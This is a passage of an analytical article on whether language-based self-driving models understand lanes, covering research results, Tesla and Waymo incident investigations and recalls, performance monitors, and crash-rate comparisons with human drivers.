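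If changing a model's reason hardly changes its path, the reason is a poor explanation of the path. But these small effects are not necessarily a fault in the driving. If the cameras still show a truck on the left, a model that ignores a false instruction to move left is probably safer than one that obeys it.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction given in each model's text with the side on which its path ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1. The Alpamayo results are close to chance, but they may exaggerate the mismatch. In the paper's examples, Alpamayo-1.5's text describes small movements around an obstacle, and a car that edges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of its original heading. Measuring the movement from the centre of the lane would be fairer.

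AutoVLA's high score is also less impressive than it looks, because in the first experiment its path depended only weakly on what its text recommended. The text and the path may agree because the model produces both from the same images and driving instruction.

In another experiment, the researchers erased the object named in a model's reason from the images and ran the model again. The new text never treated the missing object as present, so the models' reasons did depend on the images in this respect. But the path did not always follow the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text had recommended moving right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the text recommended moving left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed roughly the same.

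*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also found little connection between how well models answer questions and how well they plan. It tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car, such as a green light but not a parked van. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on these questions and error in the planned path was −0.1. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

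Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model the researchers matched it with. Chembu and colleagues attribute such losses to how developers train models for driving. But random answers would have scored 45.8%, and unreadable answers counted as wrong, so part of the deficit may come from the format of Alpamayo's answers. ImpromptuVLA, another driving model, scored 69.3%, so a driving model can do well on such questions.

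Suppose a model writes that cones have closed the right-hand lane and that the car should use the left one. If it writes nearly the same sentence without any images, the sentence shows only that the model has learned how people describe roadworks. If the sentence changes correctly when the cones move to the other side, the model can apply the rule to what it sees, and has passed a verbal form of the cue test. That would be good evidence of something an ordinary lane detector lacks, but it wouldn't show whether the planned path uses the same judgement. A wrong sentence is also inconclusive, because the path may depend on information about the open lane that the text leaves out.

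### Do these models drive better in rare situations?

The best evidence that language helps comes from *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used recordings of roadworks in American cities to train two versions of a model with 8 billion parameters. One version learned only to predict the driver's path, while the other first learned to write a decision and its cause. Larger language models supplied these explanations. The researchers gave them a list of the cones, barriers and other objects in each scene, because without it the explanations tended to focus on familiar things such as traffic lights.

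Training the model to give reasons reduced the average error in its path by 9.0%. Then rewarding it when its path agreed with the steering direction it had stated reduced the error by a further 3.0%. That reward did not measure how close the path was to the driver's, so the gain suggests that closer agreement between the model's words and its path can itself improve planning.

*SAGE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, uses language to choose between paths. The system first proposes 120 paths without using language. In 87% of 2,306 test cases from the same collection of roadworks, at least one proposal was close to the driver's path, but the system often picked a worse one. The researchers added a language model that outputs which side the hazard is on and a rough path of its own. The system then favours proposals that resemble this rough path, and checks its choice against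 rules based on the American manual for road signs and markings.

These additions reduced the average error by 8.3% and rule violations by 37%. When the language model named a side, it was correct 92.7% of the time, but 2.25% of its own sketched paths ended on the hazard side. Even uncommon contradictions like these are a reason to let another part of the system draw the final path.

Both studies measured errors on recorded images, with no car reacting to the plan, and both trained their language models specifically on roadworks. The results therefore support teaching a model to reason about roadworks, but they don't show that a rule learned from general text will carry over to a situation missing from the driving data. An example from Jiang and colleagues suggests it may not, since general-purpose models noticed the cones but planned paths far from the driver's.

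A model can also do well without language. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only model with 68 million parameters and about 1,800 hours of training data. In the AlpaSim simulator, it outperformed Alpamayo 1, which had trained on 80,000 hours, and Alpamayo 1.5. KE:SAI attributes much of the difficulty of training such models to shortcuts, including the reliance on the car's own speed described earlier. A model given points along its intended route may also steer towards a point that lies off the road. KE:SAI therefore taught the network to interpret the images first and added the speed and route points later.

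This comparison does not isolate the effect of language. KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, and the comparison left out the Alpamayo 2 models. It also covered simulated driving in general, not rare situations specifically. NVIDIA reports that training in simulation improved Alpamayo 2 Edge's driving by 48.9%, but that is relative to the same model before that training, so the figure does not measure the value of language either.

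A cleaner test would take two versions of one model, train only one version on text, and then train both on the same recordings. Both would then drive through simulated roadworks of a kind neither had encountered. *WorkDrive* comes closest, but both of its versions started from a language model.

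## Which lane errors have automated cars made on public roads?

Automated cars have steered into the gap between diverging lanes, turned into oncoming lanes and entered lanes closed for roadworks. Human drivers make the same errors. Official documents usually describe what the car did but rarely establish whether it misread the road or read it correctly and chose a bad path. Unlike a misreading, a bad choice of path may have nothing to do with what the car's networks have learned about lanes.

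The documents are also not equally reliable. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents itself and publishes its own conclusions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, can open an investigation based on complaints it has not confirmed. NHTSA also publishes recall reports, but the manufacturer supplies the information in them.

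### The gap between two lanes

On March 23, 2018, Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was steering a Model X south on US Route 101 in Mountain View, California. At a left-hand exit, the car moved out of its lane and into the gore, the paved triangle between the exit and the main road. It accelerated from 62 to about 71 miles per hour because it was no longer following another car and the driver had set a cruising speed of 75. It then hit the end of a concrete barrier, and the driver died.

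A gore has a white line on each side, as a lane does, but the lines spread apart and traffic may not use the space between them. Software that looks for a space between two lines could easily mistake it for a lane. Openpilot made a similar mistake when it followed the space between two strips of sunlight. In its 2020 report, the NTSB attributed the steering to limitations of the Autopilot system. That finding supports the view that the software misread the road, but it doesn't show what the software classified the gore as.

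The NTSB also blamed the driver's lack of response, which it attributed to overreliance on Autopilot and distraction, probably by a game on his phone. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The driver had told relatives that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before, which suggests that the error was repeatable and that he had corrected it on other days.

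Eleven days earlier, a person driving a Toyota Prius had hit the same barrier, and crews had not yet replaced the crushed cushion at its end. So people drive into that gore as well, though the two crashes may have had quite different causes.

### Oncoming lanes and turn-only lanes

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is also driver assistance, but it can change lanes and turn at junctions. On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it breaks traffic law. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 incidents. Ten of the incidents caused 23 injuries in total, and none caused a death. Many of the reports concerned red lights, but two groups concerned lanes.

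In 22 reports, a car allegedly entered oncoming lanes during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line while going straight, or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road despite wrong-way signs. In 11 reports, a car allegedly went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some complaints described more than one kind of violation, so these numbers can't be added together.

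These errors differ from losing track of a line. A car could find both yellow lines to within a centimetre and still treat the lane beyond them as one it may use, because it would have the direction of traffic wrong. Going straight on from a turn-only lane is a mistake about lane topology. In the sticker experiment described earlier, false marks on the road made a 2018 Tesla head for the oncoming side. The 2025 reports allege a similar result with no attacker involved.

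Most of the lane reports are complaints from the public. Only two of the 22 reports about oncoming lanes and four of the 11 about wrong lanes came through the system that requires companies to report certain crashes. People are more likely to complain about a frightening swerve than about a less noticeable mistake, so the reports may not reflect how common each kind of error is.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for data from its cars that would show whether they misread signs and lane markings or planned badly. By December 3, the date of its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. For each alleged crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla was to include how FSD had classified the signs and lane markings, whether that classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with map data,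 and which lane the car was aiming for.

Suppose an automated car turns into the oncoming side of a divided road. If its data show that it missed the wrong-way sign, the fault is at least partly in perception. It may instead have read the sign correctly but relied on a map that gave the wrong direction for that road. Or it may have read the sign correctly and had an accurate map, but its planner chose the path anyway. The turn would look the same to a bystander in all three cases. The third case would be the most troubling for the claim that the system understands lanes, because the system would have had the relevant facts and not used them.

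A repair can be just as hard to interpret. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action to address the problem there. If the action was specific to that junction, better behaviour there would be little evidence of how the cars would behave at other junctions with the same layout.

People also drive straight ahead from turn-only lanes. Often they know what the arrow means but noticed it too late or don't want to lose their place in the queue. A violation by itself is therefore weak evidence that a driver, human or automated, lacks the concept of a lane. Crossing into oncoming traffic is harder to explain as impatience, unless the driver is overtaking.

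Some of the cars reportedly moved into an oncoming lane with little notice, and NHTSA is also investigating whether an attentive driver would have had time to respond. The driver in Mountain View wasn't watching, but if FSD's errors sometimes leave even an attentive driver too little time, drivers are a weaker safeguard than the designers of driver assistance assume.

### Cones and closure signs

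Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, which are the clearest cases of lane markings conflicting with where a car is allowed to drive. Waymo describes the April and May events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports the autumn counts from the November recall documents.

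| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries | What marked the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | Ramp-closure signs |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | Ramp-closure signs |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Cones |
| October 1 to November 6 | Various freeways | 8 | Not specified |
| November 9 | Route 101, near Burlingame | 3 | Cones |

The Phoenix closures were planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving after these events until it had added what it calls operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between cones that closed the adjacent lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled the 3,871 vehicles whose fifth-generation system could drive on freeways without a human.

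Both situations resemble the cue test, since a closure sign or a row of cones changes whether the car may go there. In simulation, the planner PlanT 2.0 swerved for cones that weren't in its lane. Waymo's cars made the opposite error and entered a lane that cones had closed.

### "And/or"

In explaining the June recall, Waymo says that its cars could enter construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The recall report's field for the cause of the defect is blank.

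That wording allows three explanations. A car may have recognised the closure but entered it to avoid something else, it may not have recognised the closure, or it may have been avoiding something else and also not recognised the closure. Seven cars entered on May 18, and the explanation may differ between them.

A simplified planner shows why the path alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a car is approaching a hazard in its own lane, such as a slow truck, and is considering the lane beyond the cones. Let $h$ be the cost the planner assigns to staying put, $p$ the probability it gives to the other lane being closed, and $w$ the penalty for entering a closed lane. The car moves over if

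$$w \, p < h$$

With invented numbers, let $h$ be 4. If a car has a suitable penalty of 20 and puts the chance that the lane is closed at 90%, its expected penalty is 18, which is more than 4, so it stays where it is. If the same car misreads the cones and puts the chance at 10%, its expected penalty is only 2, so it moves over. A car that puts the chance at 90% but has a penalty of only 4 gets an expected penalty of 3.6, so it also moves over. The two mistaken cars drive the same path, although one misread the road and the other had its penalty set too low. Waymo's real planner is certainly more complicated, which makes it even harder to infer the cause from the path.

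Waymo's repair doesn't distinguish between the two causes either, because it addresses both. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and to give them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, and improves the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also made changes outside the driving software to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help a car that has entered one.

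The details still suggest that at least some of these errors were failures of recognition. According to the report, the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the signs. That could mean they failed to detect the signs, misread them, or read them without connecting them to the ramp ahead. In each case, the cars would have failed to work out that the ramp was closed, rather than known it was closed and given something else priority.

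The Bay Area events are more ambiguous. The cars probably detected the cones as objects to steer around, since they drove between them. If so, they failed to recognize that the cones formed a boundary and that the lane on the far side was closed. The defect also includes driving "at speed" inside the zone. A car that recognized it had entered a closure to escape a hazard would have good reason to slow down and get out again. Continuing at speed suggests that the car either didn't recognize where it was or hadn't been trained in what to do there.

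A driver can have the wrong priorities and still understand what a lane is. Someone who swerves through a row of cones to avoid a jackknifed lorry knows that the lane is closed but decides that a crash would be worse. Waymo calls its cars' priorities inappropriate, so it thinks these hazards did not justify the risk to the crew.

### A flooded lane

The explanation for another Waymo recall is clearer. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow for such water but not stop on faster roads.

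Here the car had the essential information but responded to it wrongly. The word "might" indicates that the car was not certain the water was impassable. In the simplified planner, that corresponds to a middling $p$ with too small a penalty. We can still rule out from this report that the car detected nothing unusual, which we can't do from the June report on construction zones.

The flood is also a poor test of whether a car knows what a lane is, because a flooded lane still belongs to the same traffic even if it is unsafe to drive in. A car that understood lane rules perfectly could still drive into one, as people often do. The US National Weather Service has run a campaign for years to persuade drivers to turn around at flooded roads.

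Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. It did not change the cars' understanding of water. Avoiding those roads may well be the safest response in the short term. It also means a driverless car can have a good record in difficult situations because it avoids them.

### After the repair

Waymo began installing the construction-zone software on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25, and had updated every affected vehicle by June 29. The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that another update on November 6 was supposed to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes coned off for construction.

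These appear to be the three cars that, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), were in a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. It called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after corrective action following the May events.

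Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets. It filed another recall on November 19, covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- or sixth-generation systems. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo was still working on a remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

Wilkins also quotes a description of the new defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits the phrase to the DMV, but his link leads to the federal recall report. The phrase includes faulty recognition among the causes, whereas the "and/or" in the June wording left open whether it was one. The description still leaves out what the cars took the closed lanes to be.

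The recurrence could mean that the June repair taught the cars to recognise only the closures that had already caused trouble, but it could also mean that the repair worked most of the time. The 11 entries in the autumn, against 13 listed for the spring, would be a clear improvement if Waymo's cars had passed several times as many closures, but not if they had passed the same number. The size of the recalls doesn't help estimate how many closures the cars passed, because the June recall left out the sixth-generation system.

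The DMV's order had another cause. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were creating a blockade on Interstate 280. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that as well. A shoulder can be as wide as a lane and have a clean line along it, but ordinary traffic may not use it to overtake. The police had also suspended normal use of the lanes beside it, although the lane markings were unchanged.

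Two other Waymo problems involved the same kind of temporary change. One was a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. The car apparently stopped following the officer's hand signal once it could no longer see the officer. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating its software to address this on November 6.

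The other problem is passing stopped school buses. Drivers generally have to wait while a bus's red lights are flashing, even if their lane is empty. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether an earlier Waymo repair had failed to stop its cars from passing these buses, because most of the reported violations came after the company said the repair was in place. The examination covers nearly 3,000 vehicles.

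A closed lane, an officer's signal and a stopped bus look very different, and engineers can write or train a separate response to each. A driver can treat them all as reasons why a lane isn't available at the moment. The repeated repairs are consistent with software that handles these situations one category at a time, but the public documents don't describe the software in enough detail to confirm this. Even a system with a general representation of when it may use a lane would need to recognise each cue.

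### How often do people make these errors?

Human drivers also go the wrong way. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, counted 2,008 deaths in wrong-way crashes on divided US highways from 2015 to 2018, or about 500 a year. Alcohol plays a part in more than half of such crashes, but it can't explain why an automated car turns into an oncoming lane. The death count is also hard to compare with the Tesla reports, most of which describe violations without a crash, often at ordinary junctions.

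People also drive into roadworks. In a 2024 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade body, 64% of highway contractors reported at least one crash during the previous year in a work zone where they operated. This figure is a share of companies, not a rate for drivers. It includes crashes between vehicles that were using the open lanes correctly, and leaves out drivers who entered a closure and left without hitting anything.

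That last group is the right comparison for Waymo's cars, but it is the hardest to count. A company can find in its vehicles' data that a car entered a coned-off area, and it must report safety defects to regulators. A person who weaves through cones at night, realises the mistake and weaves back usually leaves no record. The Oregon study of ghost markings counted lane departures by human drivers from video, but those drivers were choosing between old and new lines on an open road.

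If all 4,488 recalled Waymo vehicles were in service on each of the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, the 11 entries amount to roughly one per 16,000 vehicle-days, or one in about 45 years of daily service by a single car. A taxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car does, which makes the figure more impressive, but many of those days must have involved little or no freeway driving. We can't say whether people do better or worse without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove or, better still, how many closures they passed.

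The unknown number of closures also matters for judging whether the cars understand lanes. A fleet that only followed paint would enter almost every closure where the old lines continued. Suppose Waymo's cars came to 100 such closures a day, which is a guess. They would have met 4,000 in those 40 days, and 11 entries would be a failure rate of about 0.3%. Even if the true number of closures was a tenth of that, the cars must usually have responded to something besides the lines. They could have responded to the cones, or to a list of planned closures sent to them before they set off, in which case whoever compiled the list would have identified the closures for them.

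The entries were also clustered in time, with 15 of the 24 in the table happening on three days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same row of cones. Human drivers differ in attention and experience, and one who hesitates can make those behind reconsider, although a badly laid-out closure can fool a whole line of them too. A rate per mile would not show this clustering, because it treats seven cars entering one site the same as seven cars entering seven different sites, even though the crew at the one site faces all seven.

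## Does lacking a concept of a lane make a car unsafe on unfamiliar roads?

For years, critics of learned driving have predicted failures like Waymo's entries into closed lanes. They argue that a car that has learned only what roads usually look like will eventually go wrong on one that looks different, where a person would cope. The argument is a good one about the network but much weaker about the whole car, because other equipment and people can catch the network's mistakes. Critics also leave out how often people crash on roads they understand.

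The argument has five steps:

1. Roads keep producing rare layouts.
2. Training data cover only some of them.
3. On the rest, a pattern matcher has no basis for the right answer.
4. A driver who knows what a lane is does have one.
5. So the machine will fail in places where a human driver would not.

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* comes closest to making the whole argument. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, uses "edge case" for anything that a car's training under-represents. He thinks there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, and that people handle them with common sense, which machine learning lacks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar case in 2023 in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, where he wrote that more complicated domains tend to have more unanticipated outliers.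 Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, put step 3 bluntly in an older Marketplace interview, *Self-driving cars might never be able to drive themselves*. She said that a network can pick up what a stop sign is from a million images, but that this so-called deep learning doesn't actually learn. None of the three was discussing lanes in particular. Step 4 also resembles the view of Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues that people handle new situations by forming abstractions.

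Companies mostly dispute steps 2 and 3. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes tools for finding rare failures and fixing them with targeted training. The British company Wayve trains a single system to drive from experience, without relying heavily on detailed maps or hand-written rules. The Conversation presents this as a way to adapt more flexibly to new surroundings. Waymo says its software has hundreds of human lifetimes of driving experience, including simulation, so it regularly encounters situations that a single driver seldom meets.

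### How much can more data cover?

Koopman compares training data to a million lottery tickets, which will probably include a few decent prizes but not the grand prize, the one that matters most. Severe crashes are similarly rare. Each unusual situation is unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they pose a serious risk.

Whether more driving solves the problem depends on how many kinds there are. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd layout, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. Alternatively, suppose there are a million kinds, and each turns up once in 10 billion miles. Either way, a car meets some odd layout about every 10,000 miles. If a kind turns up at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance that a fleet has met it at least once after $M$ miles is

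$$1 - e^{-\lambda M}$$

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. A fleet driving that far would have met about 93% of the kinds in the first case but less than 3% of those in the second. Nobody has measured which case is closer to real roads. Koopman's view fits the second, and he expects the problem to remain unsolved for the foreseeable future. Waymo's examples of challenging situations are pedestrians who appear from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. These dangers are common, so we can't learn much from them about layouts that occur only once.

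A network doesn't need to have seen every layout if it can handle the parts separately. In an example from Koopman, if a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed pole with a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Koopman uses this example to show how many combinations ordinary parts can form, but a network that had learned what makes a stop sign temporary could handle many of them without having seen them.

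The evidence on whether networks do this is mixed. The TerraZero policies adapted to driving on the other side of the road when a map supplied the lanes, while PlanT 2.0 swerved for cones that weren't in its lane. In new places, networks that draw maps find the road much better than they divide it into lanes. USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don't Know What They Don't Know* (2025) quotes the engineer Rahul Jain on the hope that data from many settings will help large general models in unfamiliar ones. He treats it as an open question whether, for example, adding data from pavement robots would improve a driving model.

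Targeted training may not work either. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training makes unwanted behavior hard to remove, but he calls this speculation. His general claim that edge cases cause the cars' mistakes is also partly true by definition, because he says that any mistake made without an equipment fault must involve an edge case. The claim therefore can't be tested by listing mistakes.

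Step 3 is also weaker than it seems, because a network may produce the right answer even with no basis for it. A car that follows paint will do well on a mountain road it has never seen if the paint is fresh and correct. It goes wrong only where the road's appearance doesn't match the actual lane, which isn't the case on every unfamiliar road.

### Noticing that a road is strange

Step 4 is true of many roads but overstated as a general rule. Drivers who know what a lane is still lose track of theirs in snow and drift towards ghost markings, because knowing the concept isn't enough to locate a particular lane. Koopman says that people "muddle through" when they meet something new, partly by extrapolating from what they know and partly by sensing that something is wrong and slowing down. Slowing down in time doesn't require knowing where the lane is, so a car without the concept of a lane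 could do it too if it could detect when its own output had become unreliable.

Engineers have built monitors for this purpose. The simplest uses the detector's own confidence in the lines it returns. Confidence usually runs too high or too low, so a second method corrects it with labelled images from familiar roads:

$$\hat{F}_{\text{new}} = \bar{c}_{\text{new}} + (F_{\text{known}} - \bar{c}_{\text{known}})$$

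Here $\bar{c}$ is the average confidence, $F$ is the F1 score, and $\hat{F}_{\text{new}}$ is the estimated score on the new road. If confidence averages 0.75 on familiar roads where the true score is 0.60, the method subtracts 0.15 from the average confidence on any road. An average confidence of 0.70 on a new road then gives an estimate of 0.55. The method assumes that the detector is overconfident by the same amount on familiar and new roads, which may not hold when the new road is strange.

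Other monitors calculate the share of lines above a confidence threshold, measure how far the detector's internal features have moved from those in training, or compute an "energy" from the detector's raw outputs that is lower when the detector is more certain. *LanePerf* compared these methods with a new one, which combines the detector's features for each line with a general image network's description of the whole scene. A small network trained on labelled clips uses both to estimate an F1 score. The paper tested all six methods on predicting the CLRNet detector's F1 score for types of scene, weather and times of day that neither CLRNet nor the monitors had trained on.

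| Method | Average error in estimated F1 | Rank correlation with true F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LanePerf | 0.117 | 0.727 |
| Plain confidence | 0.130 | 0.669 |
| Feature distance | 0.168 | 0.628 |
| Corrected confidence | 0.176 | 0.669 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.183 | 0.635 |
| Energy | 0.213 | 0.559 |

An average error of 0.117 is large when CLRNet's true scores averaged between 0.37 and 0.63 across the conditions. Both CLRNet and the monitor, LanePerf, did worst in car parks. CLRNet's score there fell to 0.37, from 0.60 on the residential streets it had trained on, and LanePerf's estimates were off by an average of 0.188, about half the true score. Corrected confidence did worse than plain confidence, probably because the correction fitted the familiar roads too closely.

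The rank correlation is high enough for the estimates to help engineers choose which recordings to label first. The estimates are less useful as an alarm in a moving car, because each one in these tests covered a clip of about 200 images. When a detector returns no lines, an estimate based only on its confidence is zero, even if the car is turning and there are no lines to find. LanePerf fixes this fault because it can use the rest of the scene to detect when an empty answer may be correct.

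All of these methods can still miss a confident mistake. At roadworks on a clear day, for example, sharp old lines might run straight on with a row of cones across them. The detector finds the old lines easily, so its confidence is high. The light, asphalt and paint all resemble the training images, so the features are close to those seen in training. The monitor has learned to predict agreement with labelled lines, so if its labels traced paint, nothing in its training would lead it to give the old lines a low score. The drop in openpilot's confidence near the dirt patches is encouraging, but those patches disturbed the detection of the lines themselves, which old paint doesn't do.

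Another option is to run several separately trained networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. LanePerf left this out because it requires too much computation. This method would also miss any shortcut that all the networks had learned from the same data, and the smudges designed for one detector often fooled others.

### Maps, lidar and people on call

A car can also get the right answer from a high-definition map instead of its networks' understanding of the scene. The map already records which lane goes where, so an odd permanent layout is no harder than an ordinary one. It doesn't help with a closure set up an hour ago unless somebody has reported it.

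Lidar measures distances with pulses of its own laser light, so a bar of sunlight that looks like paint to a camera needn't look like paint to a lidar. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, Waymo's newest system has four lidars, 13 cameras and six radars. These sensors should prevent many of the errors that shadows cause in single-camera detectors. They can also locate every cone in a row to within centimetres, but their measurements don't show that the row closes the lane behind it.

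Operators can avoid the problem by limiting where their cars drive. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars use only roads that have already been mapped, and Waymo stopped using freeways when its cars kept entering closures. Such a fleet encounters unfamiliar conditions mostly when a road has changed since it was mapped. A car sold to the public has less of this protection because its owner can take it almost anywhere.

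Driverless companies also keep people on call. In certain uncommon situations, a Waymo car can request information about its surroundings from a remote human agent. Koopman sees this as an admission by the industry that it can't train for every edge case, and says the helpers are essential to safety. Waymo replies that remote help has been part of the design from the start, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry best practice. The two positions are compatible, since a service can be safe because people supply what the software lacks.

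For this to work, Koopman says, the car must detect when it needs help, which is the same problem the monitors have. The car in the roadworks example above would never have requested it. The helper also needs to understand the scene, perhaps including a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back. That can take tens of seconds while the traffic keeps moving, and the helper may lack the controls to resolve the situation. Helpers also make mistakes that the car can't detect. If a car requests help identifying a red light and the helper says it isn't red, the car will probably drive through it.

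### How often do driverless cars crash?

Step 5 compares the machine with a human driver, so crash records are relevant. All the good ones concern Waymo, because other companies don't publish how far their cars drive without a human. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier comparison by Waymo researchers, published in a peer-reviewed journal. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

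| Study | Driverless miles | What counts | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 82% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% lower |
| Kusano and colleagues, to January 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury in a crash between vehicles at a junction | 96% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Crashes a person would normally report to police | 68% lower |

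All of these figures count crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The IIHS figure rests on only 64 driverless crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Compared with human drivers, the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's figure.

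Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. The effect on Waymo's overall result is smaller than that figure suggests. Airbags in a Waymo car deploy even when the car is empty, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less common.

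How safe Waymo looks also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The usual benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Gothamist reports that some researchers would rather compare Waymo with professional for-hire drivers, whom they consider 14 times safer than typical drivers. If that figure is right and applies to serious injuries, for-hire drivers' serious-injury rate would be about 93% below average, leaving Waymo little or no advantage over them. Waymo disputes the researchers' method and says no public data exist for a proper comparison with taxi drivers.

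Jang compared the mix of crash types, which average rates don't show, using 576 driverless incidents from 2021 to 2024. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers, depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share, though that result depends more on how a language model classified the companies' reports. In rear-end crashes that met a minimum severity, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind.

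Waymo's low number of single-vehicle crashes is useful evidence that its cars don't often lose their lane, since a car that did would hit kerbs, poles and barriers. Waymo reports two single-vehicle crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have had about 72 over the same distance. The evidence on head-on crashes, which a car in an oncoming lane would tend to cause, is less clear. Nine set off an airbag, against about 13 expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. Other drivers crossing over may have caused some or all of the nine.

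These results describe mapped surface streets in a few cities with little snow. They exclude freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo also hasn't driven enough miles yet for a separate result on deaths. Most lane errors never enter crash statistics, including the entries into closed freeway lanes, which caused no collisions.

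Waymo argues that its crash rates couldn't be so low if its cars failed in many of the challenging situations that people handle. This is right about situations common enough to affect the crash rate, but a car could fail in every very rare situation and still have a low crash rate.

### One layout, a hundred cars

Suppose a hypothetical fleet meets an odd layout once every 10,000 miles and chooses the wrong lane in 1% of those encounters, or once per million miles. Even if every wrong lane injured someone, which is far too pessimistic, adding those injuries to Waymo's current injury-crash rate would give 1.67 per million miles, less than half the human rate. So a fleet can make errors that no attentive driver would make and still prevent many injuries.

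Suppose a crew closes an airport exit one evening with an unusual arrangement of cones, and 100 of the fleet's cars pass it that night. At a 1% failure rate, one car would take the wrong lane on average. If the cars failed independently, as human drivers do when their attention lapses, the chance of ten or more taking the wrong lane would be below one in ten million.

But the cars run the same software. The 1% might instead mean that the software fails every time on one layout in a hundred and never on the others. There is then a 99% chance that nothing happens at the exit and a 1% chance that all 100 cars drive into the closure. If $n$ is the number of cars, $p$ the failure rate and $\rho$ the correlation between any two cars' failures, the variance in the number of failures is

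$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

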